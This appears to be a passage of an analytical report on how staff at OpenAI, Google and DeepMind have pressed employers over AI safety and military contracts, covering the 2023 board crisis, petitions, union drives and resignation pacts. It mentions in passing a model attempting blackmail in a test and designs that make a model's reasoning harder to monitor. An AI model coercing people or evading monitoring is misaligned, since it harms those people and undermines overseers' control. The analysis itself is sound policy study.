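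In a May 2024 interview, quoted in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner offered a darker explanation, saying that employees "were really afraid of what might happen to them" if they opposed Altman, because they had seen him retaliate. She was on the losing side and had not worked among the staff, but some employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. Fear of standing out probably explains the last 200 signatures better than the first 500, since anyone who had not signed by Monday evening was one of a few dozen people Altman could easily identify if he returned. The rising count alone does not show that people signed out of fear, because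 any popular letter gains names as it circulates.

The board made this worse by explaining so little. Staff complained in the letter that it had "never provided any written evidence", although the directors had plenty. Sutskever had spent months collecting it, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), and Toner said executives had sent the board screenshots. The directors had kept the evidence from Altman before firing him because they feared he would outmanoeuvre them, but they had less reason to keep it from staff afterwards. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

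Publishing the evidence might not have changed many minds. Sutskever conceded that much of his memo relied on what Murati had told him, and that he had not checked it with the other people involved. Murati herself was already pressing the directors for a fuller justification. But without the evidence, employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a one-sentence accusation from four people, most of whom they rarely saw.

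These motives are hard to separate because each was a reason to sign the same letter. Someone protecting her shares and someone trying to keep safety researchers out of Microsoft both needed OpenAI to survive, and by Monday most people believed it would survive only with Altman. That belief, more than greed or devotion, seems to best explain why as many as 97% signed. We can't tell from that figure how many would have signed if their shares had been worthless.

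### What the board conceded

Staff did not get everything in the letter, and Microsoft got something that was not in it.

| Staff's demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Every director resigns | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor joined as chair, with Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary |
| Altman and Brockman reinstated | Both returned to the company, but at first to no seat on the board |
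| None | Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board |
| None | The new board promised an independent review |

In their messages to staff, Altman and Taylor thanked employees for standing firm, and Altman said OpenAI had not lost a single one of them.

Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement had accurately explained its reasons. It also found that the directors had rushed, had not warned any of the main parties, and had given Altman no chance to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that the review examined, although Sutskever testified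 that he had no reason to doubt their independence.

WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development, which seems to contradict the popular account of cautious directors trying to stop a reckless chief executive. But the directors' complaint that they could not trust what Altman told them mattered for safety, even if no single product alarmed them. Toner told an interviewer that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). Murati testified that Altman falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). McCauley testified that the directors had little confidence that they could make informed decisions (Courthouse News). A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon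 Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict did not settle whether each of these accounts was true.

If they are accurate, the old board was a poor check on releases long before staff intervened. It had the authority to delay a launch but depended on Altman to tell it that one was coming.

The record only partly shows whether oversight then weakened further. The board lost Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, along with McCauley and the company's chief scientist. In March 2024 it added a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former general counsel of Sony and the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, and Altman regained his seat. Campbell testified that she worried about the new members lacking "the same kind of safety experience". But the board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous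 hotline for whistleblowers and created new committees. The only committee OpenAI named in March was for mission and strategy, and the Safety and Security Committee came later.

By the end of 2024 OpenAI had also disbanded two teams that worked on long-term safety, and about half of Campbell's colleagues on one of them left the company. The settlement may not have caused this, because Campbell described a shift from research towards commercial products over the years she worked there, and the old board might not have stopped it. There is better reason to think that the episode made it harder for the board to dismiss Altman. Directors kept the legal right to do so, but they would now have to expect most of the staff to leave with him. This is an inference from what happened in 2023, since no later board has tried to dismiss him.

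### Hold-up or correction?

The episode is an imperfect example of hold-up because staff were not asking for better financial terms. Thrive had offered to buy their shares before the board dismissed Altman, and staff were trying to keep a deal they already expected. Altman's return, their stated demand, would also rescue the sale, so the board could satisfy both their principles and their financial interests without a side payment.

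Hold-up better describes the change in control. Employees had no say in who sat on the board before the dismissal, but by the end they had removed three directors, and a man they had suggested was chair. They did this by exploiting the company's dependence on them when it had billions of dollars committed and customers were already asking rivals for alternatives. Microsoft and other investors pushed for the same result. Only the directors, whose duty was to all of humanity, represented users and the public.

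There is a strong case that staff corrected a mistake in how the board fired Altman. WilmerHale found that the board acted hastily and without a full inquiry, and Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. The directors also misjudged whether OpenAI could survive the decision, which employees were well placed to know. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, but this leaves open whether a reasonable board could have removed him anyway. Several people who signed the letter to bring him back have since confirmed under oath much of what the board held against him.

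Staff could have asked to see the evidence before issuing their ultimatum. Shear had promised to hire an independent investigator in his first 30 days to look into the dismissal. Murati, Campbell and others feared that the company would not last that long, and they may have been right. But waiting would also have put the share sale at risk, because Thrive's offer was due to close in about two weeks and WilmerHale's review took three months.

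## Google, 2018 to 2026: petitions over contracts and an ethics council

OpenAI's staff got their way in 2023 by threatening to leave together. Joining a protest at Google has usually required less of employees. In 2018, staff signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a handful resigned, which was enough to end a Pentagon contract. In April 2026, Google signed a much broader Pentagon contract within about a day of receiving a similar letter.

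### Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones, partly to help choose targets. Google's staff learned in March 2018 that Google was working on it. By April, Belfield writes, 3,000 of them had signed an open letter in protest. Later accounts, including The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, put the number at roughly 4,000. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then employed about 85,000 people, so by the higher count almost one in twenty signed. Far fewer resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, mentions "several" resignations, and Gizmodo reported about a dozen in May 2018.

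In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published a set of principles for its AI work, which ruled out building AI weapons and any surveillance tools that would breach international norms. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the protest may explain only part of that decision.

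Giving up Maven itself cost Google little, since the contract was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon lost a very capable supplier but kept the project, because the data-analysis company Palantir took it over. Tom's Hardware values the programme today at $13 billion, which makes Palantir the clearest winner from the protest. Palantir is less sensitive to public opinion than Google because, as Belfield had observed, it sells mostly to large clients, so another protest was less likely to succeed there.

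Nobody has shown that the end of the contract made people living under the drones any safer. They may have gained from a delay, or they may have lost if Google's engineers would have built a system that made fewer mistakes. The weapons pledge was probably worth more to them than the end of the contract, because it covered everything Google might build later and lasted more than six years.

In August 2018 staff discovered that Google was planning a censored search engine for China and circulated another letter. Two organisers wrote that relying on employees to fight each dubious project in turn was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

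### The ethics council, 2019

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year and advise the company on questions such as facial recognition. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her because of her opposition to legal protections for transgender people and her views on immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the whole council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

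The staff's objection had some relevance to the council's work, because AI systems can misclassify transgender people or help officials track immigrants, and the signatories did not trust James to judge such uses fairly. But Google had wanted a range of political views, and a council without conservatives would have had trouble advising on behalf of a public that includes many of them. James later complained in the Washington Post about the hostility she had faced.

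The petition concerned one council member, but Google responded by removing the whole council. Outsiders lost a group who would have heard about some of Google's plans early and did not depend on it for a salary. The loss was modest, since Google had picked the members and could ignore them, and the council had no power over releases. But Google gave up almost nothing by conceding, and it avoided some scrutiny. Seven years later, DeepMind staff who had voted to unionise were demanding an independent ethics body, as Lovely reports.

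### Dismissals and a dropped pledge

Google soon went back to military and security work. In 2021 it and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google had therefore agreed in advance not to make the concession that protesters were most likely to demand. In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme.

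On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired about 28 people that week and more in the following days. According to the newsletter HR NEWS, the often-quoted total of 50 comes from No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign group behind the protest, and Google confirmed further dismissals but not the number. Google said that everyone it fired had directly disrupted its offices. Some of the fired workers replied that many of those dismissed had never gone inside. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that polices retaliation against workers, and nobody has reported an outcome.

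The dismissals do not show that Google would fire people over a petition, because occupying an office is a bigger step than signing a letter, but they probably still made signing feel riskier. Organising had also become harder. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google responded to that episode by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, began posting news articles about Nimbus on internal channels in 2025. She told Breese that the company deleted any that contained the word "genocide", citing a rule against aggressive language.

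In February 2025 Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledge from its principles. Demis Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, citing global competition for AI leadership. He had accepted Google's offer for DeepMind in 2014 partly because Google promised that militaries would never use its technology. Lovely recounts that when a journalist asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to keep working on advanced AI, he said no and pointed to geopolitical uncertainty. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Staff could not prevent it, because what they had obtained in 2018 was a published promise that management could later delete.

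### The joint letter of February 2026

By early 2026 the Pentagon was asking AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused unless the contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, limits that became known as its red lines. In response, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic sued.

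On 26 February employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to "continue to refuse" what Anthropic had refused. They believed the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signatures from Google and 40 from OpenAI that evening. The totals later reached nearly 1,000 from Google and more than 100 from OpenAI, according to Lovely. That is about 0.5% of Alphabet's staff and a little over 1% of OpenAI's, based on the workforce figures in the Axios article.

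OpenAI signed with the Pentagon the next day. Its contract allowed "all lawful purposes", with some restrictions, and on 2 March the company announced additional language stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" (*Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). The limit also covers personal data that the government buys. This closes a gap, because legal experts told Nolan that US authorities may lawfully buy data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance. OpenAI added that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

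At least one contract term did change within days of the letter, but it is hard to give the letter much of the credit. It was written before the contract existed, and Sam Altman was already saying publicly that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, as Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported on the day he reached the deal. After he signed it, employees criticised the terms in public, and some customers cancelled ChatGPT and moved to Anthropic's Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's app store. The criticism and lost customers together seem a better explanation for the amendment, and the news site The Decoder attributes it to both. Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In its own account, OpenAI credits its discussions with the Pentagon and does not mention staff.

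The amendment mainly benefits Americans. It offers nothing to people in other countries whom the US military might watch, and it doesn't change the weapons clause, which bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI argues that its technical arrangements add protection because it runs the models in the cloud, controls the safety filters and involves its own security-cleared staff. The public cannot easily check any of this. In September 2026 The Intercept obtained a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a draft it had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, but the company has not released the full contract.

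### Google's classified agreement

No comparable change followed at Google, which was still negotiating. On 27 April more than 600 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not enforce any limits because it would be unable to see how the military used its Gemini models on secret networks. About a third signed anonymously for fear of retaliation. Reports differ on whether Google signed the agreement that day or the next.

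Under its agreement with Google, the Pentagon may now use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Both of Anthropic's red lines appear in the agreement, but only as a statement that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance, or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told reporters that this wording has no legal force, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google also accepted that it had no right to veto lawful military decisions, and agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI had kept control of its own.

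The staff's campaign may have influenced Google's opening position. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports the letter's organisers as saying that Google had proposed language that would prevent both uses. If it did, the Pentagon got most of that language removed in negotiations.

The deal gave military users access to another leading model, Gemini. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson listed logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance among the uses the company supports. Many of these uses would trouble few of the signatories. But people whom the military watches or targets cannot find out whether Gemini was used, and Google may not know either.

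Google did turn down one military project that year, withdrawing on 11 February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that commanders could direct by voice. It cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reports that records Bloomberg reviewed show the decision followed an internal ethics review. Both staff letters came later, so neither can have caused the withdrawal. If the records are right, a few reviewers with a formal role in the decision stopped a military project, which 600 signatories could not do. However, the reviewers were considering technology designed to control weapons, which is easier to refuse than general access to a model.

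### Belfield's conditions, six years on

Belfield tried to explain the successes of 2018 using five conditions for workers' bargaining power from labour economics: the company's products, the structure of bargaining, how hard staff are to replace, the state of the job market, and workers' commitment to acting together. He thought all of them except the structure of bargaining favoured AI staff.

Companies with consumer products can still lose customers over a dispute, as OpenAI did, but only if people hear about it. Google's agreement drew much less attention. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the agreement because Google had never clearly announced it to them.

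Employers already had the advantage in bargaining in 2020, when few technology workers had a union and many had signed confidentiality agreements. The DeepMind vote shifts that balance slightly towards workers.

Belfield's third and fourth conditions now affect top researchers and ordinary engineers differently. He expected the supply of trained people to grow, and wondered whether demand would keep up. For the best researchers it clearly has, judging by their pay. Ordinary engineers have been through rounds of layoffs, and their employers hope that AI will do more of their work. A mass petition depends on thousands of these engineers, who have more to fear from annoying their managers than they did in 2018.

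Commitment has fallen too, at least by the crude measure of signatures. Almost 5% of Alphabet's staff opposed Maven, while 0.3% signed the April 2026 letter. The comparison is a little unfair because the later figure counts only those who had signed by the day the letter was delivered, and the total grew to about 1,000 within a week. HR NEWS reports that, according to Liguori, colleagues at DeepMind broadly agree on Anthropic's red lines but disagree about military work in general, and many think the West has to defend itself against Russia and China. Belfield had warned that a larger AI workforce might be less cohesive.

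His five conditions mostly concern what staff can do to the company, but what the company loses by giving in has changed at least as much. In 2018 Google gave up a few million dollars. In 2026, deals of this kind were worth up to $200 million each, according to a Reuters figure in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing. Staff pressure that was enough to change Google's decision in 2018 could easily be too weak in 2026.

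Belfield also treated employees, managers and the government as three "veto players", all of whom had to agree before American AI companies would work widely on autonomous weapons. This describes a single company better than the industry, since the Pentagon needs only some suppliers to agree. OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Reflection accepted similar terms. If Google had refused, its rivals could have taken the business, much as Palantir took Maven. The organisers of the joint letter tried to solve this problem by uniting staff at two companies. The leaders of those companies still signed with the Pentagon, and the letter had not committed its signatories to do anything if that happened.

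Liguori reached much the same conclusion. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said after resigning in October 2026.

### A concession to former staff

She was one of several people who left over Google's military work that year. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported a director's resignation in June, and Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, quit in October. None of these departures changed the Pentagon agreement.

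They did win a different concession, over a contract clause that barred British employees from criticising Google for life. Kirsch had raised it in a formal whistleblowing disclosure in September, without result. On 21 October he posted the clause online and Liguori described it to the BBC. Nine days later, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google has since dropped the lifetime restriction for new hires, but existing contracts still contain it.

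Google gave up less than it might seem, because British law already voids any such clause where it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, for example about a crime or a danger to health and safety. The Pentagon gave up nothing. Departing staff gained the most, since they can now criticise Google with less fear of a lawsuit. The public may also benefit if former staff use that freedom to describe what Google is building.

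## Union drives and resignation pacts at AI companies in 2026

Google signed its classified Pentagon agreement in April 2026 over the objections of more than 600 employees. About a week later, DeepMind staff in London asked the company to recognise a union. In the United States, people worried about AI risk are encouraging researchers to form looser groups, or to pledge to resign together if their employer crosses a stated line. The organisers hope to regain leverage that petitions no longer give staff. But labour law in both countries mainly gives staff rights to bargain over pay and working conditions. A group strong enough to stop a release could also accept money to let it go ahead.

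### The drive at Google DeepMind

The campaign at Google DeepMind began in February 2025, when Alphabet dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) quotes a DeepMind developer who said that leaders had ignored a couple of petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and had given "non-answers" to questions at staff meetings.

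Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind then voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with CWU and a second union, Unite. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* dates the vote to April, when staff had heard that a Pentagon deal was close, while CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) dates it to May. Only existing CWU members took part, though newspapers called it a vote to unionise, and the union did not say how many had voted. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying there had been "no vote to unionize".

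The organisers want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds. They have not asked for money. If Google ignores them, they may withhold improvements to Gemini in "research strikes", according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had never had very direct leverage at Google, and that protests worked by making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. The researcher hoped a union could win more direct leverage, such as a seat in deployment reviews or on Alphabet's board.

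On 19 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters reported that the two sides had 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend, before the unions could try to force recognition. John Chadfield, CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that managers had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees both for and against a union.

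On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a tribunal that can declare a union recognised against the employer's wishes. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) covers an earlier case they brought over Google UK, but Google still had no recognised union in Britain in May 2026.

The committee's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out the rules for applications since 30 October 2026. The committee will accept a case only if at least 10% of the workers the union wants to represent are members. If more than half are members, the committee can declare the union recognised without a ballot. If it calls a ballot, the union needs a majority of those who vote.

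Press reports give different numbers of eligible staff, probably because they describe slightly different groups. In May the unions cited at least 1,000 people tied to the London office. In November WIRED reported roughly 1,000 in product-focused roles, whereas *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200 for the whole office. The committee will decide whom the union would represent if the two sides cannot agree, and Google has to give the committee a list of those workers. The gap matters little in practice, since the unions would need either 100 or 120 members to pass the 10% test. The organisers hope that more than half of the office will vote. If exactly half of 1,200 people voted, 301 votes would win.

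DeepMind's staff had still not voted on 1 December, when Steinhorn described the ballot as upcoming. The 98% result is weak evidence of how they will vote, because people who have joined a union usually want their employer to recognise one. In a recent ballot at the games developer Rockstar, 75.3% of voters rejected recognition on a turnout of 93.2%, according to LBC's *GTA developer Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition deal*. If turnout at DeepMind were as high, organisers would need about 560 votes to win. If they lost, the same unions could not apply again for the same group of workers for three years.

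Recruiting should at least get easier. Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

### What a recognised union could make Google discuss

Organisers told Steinhorn that Google's legal argument is that employees may negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts and technologies they work on. The company had used similar words in May, when it declined "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), although staff had not raised those subjects.

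Google is largely right about what the law can force it to discuss. When a union wins recognition through the committee, the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines collective bargaining as negotiations over pay, hours and holidays. Oxford University Press's *Additional chapter* on trade unions notes that this phrase includes rostering, following a 2017 case against the airline Jet2.com, but excludes pensions. A ban on military work is almost certainly excluded too, given that pensions are.

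However, the Act lets the two sides add any subject they both agree on, before or after recognition. Google could therefore choose to negotiate over an ethics body, but the law doesn't require it to. Even over pay, Google would have to negotiate but not to agree.

| Demand | Can UK law make Google negotiate? | Who gains if Google agrees |
|---|---|---|
| End US and Israeli military use | No | People those militaries watch or target, unless a rival supplies the same service |
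| Restore the weapons pledge | No | The same people, until management drops it again |
| Independent ethics body | No | Users and the public, if it has the power to delay a release |
| Individual right to refuse work | Probably not | Staff who object, and others only if Google cannot reassign the work |
| Higher pay (not demanded so far) | Yes | Staff |

A union may still strike over a subject that Google refuses to discuss, but it risks a lawsuit. British unions are immune from some legal claims when they act in a trade dispute, which the Act's *Part V Industrial action* defines as one "wholly or mainly" about matters such as terms of employment, duties or discipline. In a 1998 case that went to the Court of Appeal, a judge had halted a planned series of strikes after concluding that they had "a wholly political flavour". A strike to end Google's work for the Pentagon might meet the same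 objection. It would also concern events outside Britain, which count only if the outcome is likely to affect the strikers' own working conditions or duties. A strike for the right to refuse military work would be easier to defend, since it is about what Google can require its employees to do.

The union therefore has a legal incentive to present an ethical dispute as an employment dispute, and perhaps to call a strike over pay when its members are angry about something else. People outside the company would then struggle to know what the union really wanted, or whether a pay rise had settled the matter.

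### American safety unions

Few American technologists belong to unions. Steinhorn cites official figures of 3.7% in computer and mathematical occupations, against 10% in other industries. Advocates of safety unions mostly do not expect AI staff to hold a formal workplace election. The National Labor Relations Act already gives some protection to two or more employees who act together over working conditions, whatever they call themselves. Their employer may not fire them for belonging to the group, talking to its other members or planning joint demands. One such group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, is supporting employees who want to organise and exploring other approaches.

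A formally recognized union can make the employer bargain over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment, which lawyers call mandatory subjects. Most decisions about business strategy, presumably including when to release a model, are permissive subjects. Either side can refuse to discuss them, and neither may hold up an agreement on mandatory subjects over them. Some safety demands, such as protection for whistleblowers or the size of a safety team, could be mandatory because they affect people's jobs. The danger that a model might kill everyone probably could not be, because lawyers would treat such a disaster as a working condition only if it damaged the workplace more than it damaged everything else.

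Advocates reply that the law hardly matters when researchers are so scarce. If a dozen of the best threatened to walk out, the company would want to negotiate even if it didn't have to, and firing them would be a public relations disaster. This is plausible for the best dozen, but a larger strike would include many people who are easier to replace. An American company can permanently replace employees who strike over pay or conditions, leaving them to wait for a vacancy, but it must give strikers their jobs back if they were striking over its own breach of labour law. Those who strike over a safety issue unconnected with their work may have no protection from dismissal.

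The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, fire, discipline or direct others. A title such as "team lead" does not determine whether someone is a supervisor, but some of the researchers a company would least like to lose probably meet the definition. Many other researchers are on work visas and cannot risk losing their jobs. A safety union would therefore depend heavily on well-paid citizens and permanent residents who do not manage anyone.

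The most ambitious proposal would link staff at competing companies. Suppose OpenAI's leaders wanted to adopt a design that made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic would otherwise adopt it first. OpenAI's staff could refuse to build it and ask colleagues at Anthropic to promise a strike if their company tried. Neither company would then have to fear the other getting ahead, although Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek still might. In an extreme case, staff could negotiate the beginnings of a pause and press their employers to accept it.

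Executives who made such a deal themselves could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The law gives agreements between groups of workers more latitude, but staff could lose it if they were merely carrying out a private understanding between two chief executives, or if their demand had no plausible connection with working conditions. Some advocates would go ahead in borderline cases anyway, because they expect human-level AI to arrive before the courts rule.

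Staff could use the same links to raise their pay. In the surplus model, a company that loses its veto-holders falls back on replacing them, and would look for many of the replacements at rival laboratories. An alliance that also covered those laboratories would weaken that fallback, so staff could demand more of anything they wanted.

### A pact to resign

A resignation pact would not require a union. Researchers would sign identical contracts promising to leave if their employer crossed certain red lines. A third party could keep the names confidential, tell the employer how many people had signed, and decide whether the employer had crossed a line.

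Imagine a researcher with $3 million of unvested equity. She values stopping a dangerous release at $V$, and the company gives in to the threat with probability $p$. If it gives in, she keeps her shares. Signing is worthwhile for her if

$$pV > (1-p) \times \$3\text{ million}.$$

If she makes the threat alone and has a 1% chance of success, $V$ has to be above $297 million. If 500 signatures raise the chance to 50%, $V$ only has to be above $3 million. But the second figure assumes that the pact would fail without her. If 499 colleagues are going to sign anyway, she can let them take the risk. One remedy is a pact that commits nobody to resigning until 500 people have joined.

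A larger problem arises if the company releases the model despite the pact. A signatory with $3 million at stake would then lose it by resigning, and her resignation may no longer prevent anything. The company can guess that many signatories would find a reason to stay. OpenAI's staff had the opposite incentive in November 2023, because threatening to leave was a way to protect their shares. Under a safety pact, staff would have to give up shares they could keep by doing nothing.

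Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned alone in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Giving up the shares made his warning harder to dismiss as self-serving, but after resigning he had nothing left to withhold from Anthropic.

The signatories would also have to agree on the red lines. Hardly anyone would give up millions of dollars because a model had attempted blackmail in a test, but a line that only a catastrophe could cross would be useless. An employer could also look for loopholes in the wording and keep developing its models without technically crossing a red line. Advocates have suggested that non-profit research organisations, which are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B work visas, could hire foreign researchers who resigned. These organisations would need real work for dozens of expensive people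 who might all arrive in the same week or never arrive.

A pact could still be informative even if nobody resigned. If a company advertised its commitment to safety but almost none of its staff would sign, customers and regulators would have some reason to doubt that commitment.

### Would a union settle for money?

So far, DeepMind's organisers have given no sign that they would drop their ethical demands in exchange for higher pay. They are well paid, they have published a list of those demands, and one organiser, Sofia Liguori, resigned because she was ashamed to work for Google. But Google has not tested this by offering them raises like those it gave DeepMind's founders and staff in 2017.

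Recognition could make a settlement of that kind more likely. A majority of a large workforce would choose the union's priorities, and the people who started the campaign might be a minority. Suppose 300 of 1,000 employees would not drop their objection to military work at any price, and the other 700 would drop it for a 10% rise. The 300 would lose a vote on that offer.

An individual right to refuse work would protect objecting staff better, because their colleagues could not trade it away. But Google could still give the work to any of the other 700, so the right would do little for the people whom the military watches or targets. An ethics body with outside members would be harder to buy off, since those members would gain nothing from a pay rise for DeepMind's staff. But the staff would have to win such a body first, and they could trade away that demand like any other.

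Publicity offers some protection, because anyone following the dispute knows what the organisers demanded in May and would notice if they settled for a pay rise and no ethics body. An informal group that made its demands privately, as some American researchers might prefer, could settle without anyone outside the company finding out.

### Organising against their own replacement

Advocates of American safety unions suggest that the unions first take up recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Safety researchers fear that people would lose control of the process. It would also eliminate AI researchers' jobs, which makes it a workplace issue under labour law and might attract members who do not worry about AI safety.

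Employees' concern for their jobs and concern about harm to outsiders overlap only up to a point. Suppose a laboratory would save $50 million by automating a research team, whose members would lose $30 million in future pay. With fewer people checking the work, outsiders would face an expected harm of $40 million. The total losses would exceed the savings by $20 million. But the laboratory could pay the team $40 million to accept automation, leaving the laboratory and the team each $10 million better off while outsiders bore all the harm. The team's fear for its jobs would make the laboratory pay more for its consent, but wouldn't prevent the automation.

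Supporters of organising at AI companies have mentioned terms that unions usually seek, such as severance pay, notice periods, profit-sharing and protection for unvested shares. These would help researchers replaced by an AI system, but would not slow the replacement or make it safer. Self-interest can also lead staff to resist useful changes. A human team would have a reason to oppose an automated test that replaced it, even if the test found more flaws than the team did.

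Other demands would serve both purposes. Staff could ask a laboratory to publish how much of its research is done by AI systems, or insist that a person review certain decisions before training continues. To tell which kind of demand staff are making, one can ask whether they would still press it if the company guaranteed every researcher's salary for life.

The figures suggest that AI systems already do a large amount of research, mostly under supervision. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although it used its own models to make that assessment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than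 half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), an independent test with less favorable findings, gave AI agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Supporters of unions argue that researchers should organise now, because AI systems could start making them obsolete as soon as 2027. Some of DeepMind's organisers agree that they should act before the company can claim that researchers are replaceable. There is little evidence that automation has weakened researchers' leverage yet. The employees who told Nolan that staff had lost leverage since 2018 blamed cost-cutting, layoffs across the industry and companies' spending on AI. That spending can leave less money for staff even if no AI system does anyone's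 job. DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn, and its human resources team worries about people leaving.

Partial automation could even increase staff leverage for a while. If AI tools let one researcher oversee three times as many experiments, her absence would hold up three times as much work. The company's bargaining position improves only when the tools can work without her oversight or someone else can quickly take over. This could happen suddenly, so researchers who wait for clear evidence that their leverage is shrinking may act too late to use it.

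### Pacing the Frontier

More than 1,200 AI workers, including senior executives, took a different approach in July 2026 by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that asked the US government for help. They did not threaten to strike or resign, so their employers had no walkout to avert with concessions. The government could also apply a rule to every American laboratory, and it has to answer to voters, while a union answers only to its members.

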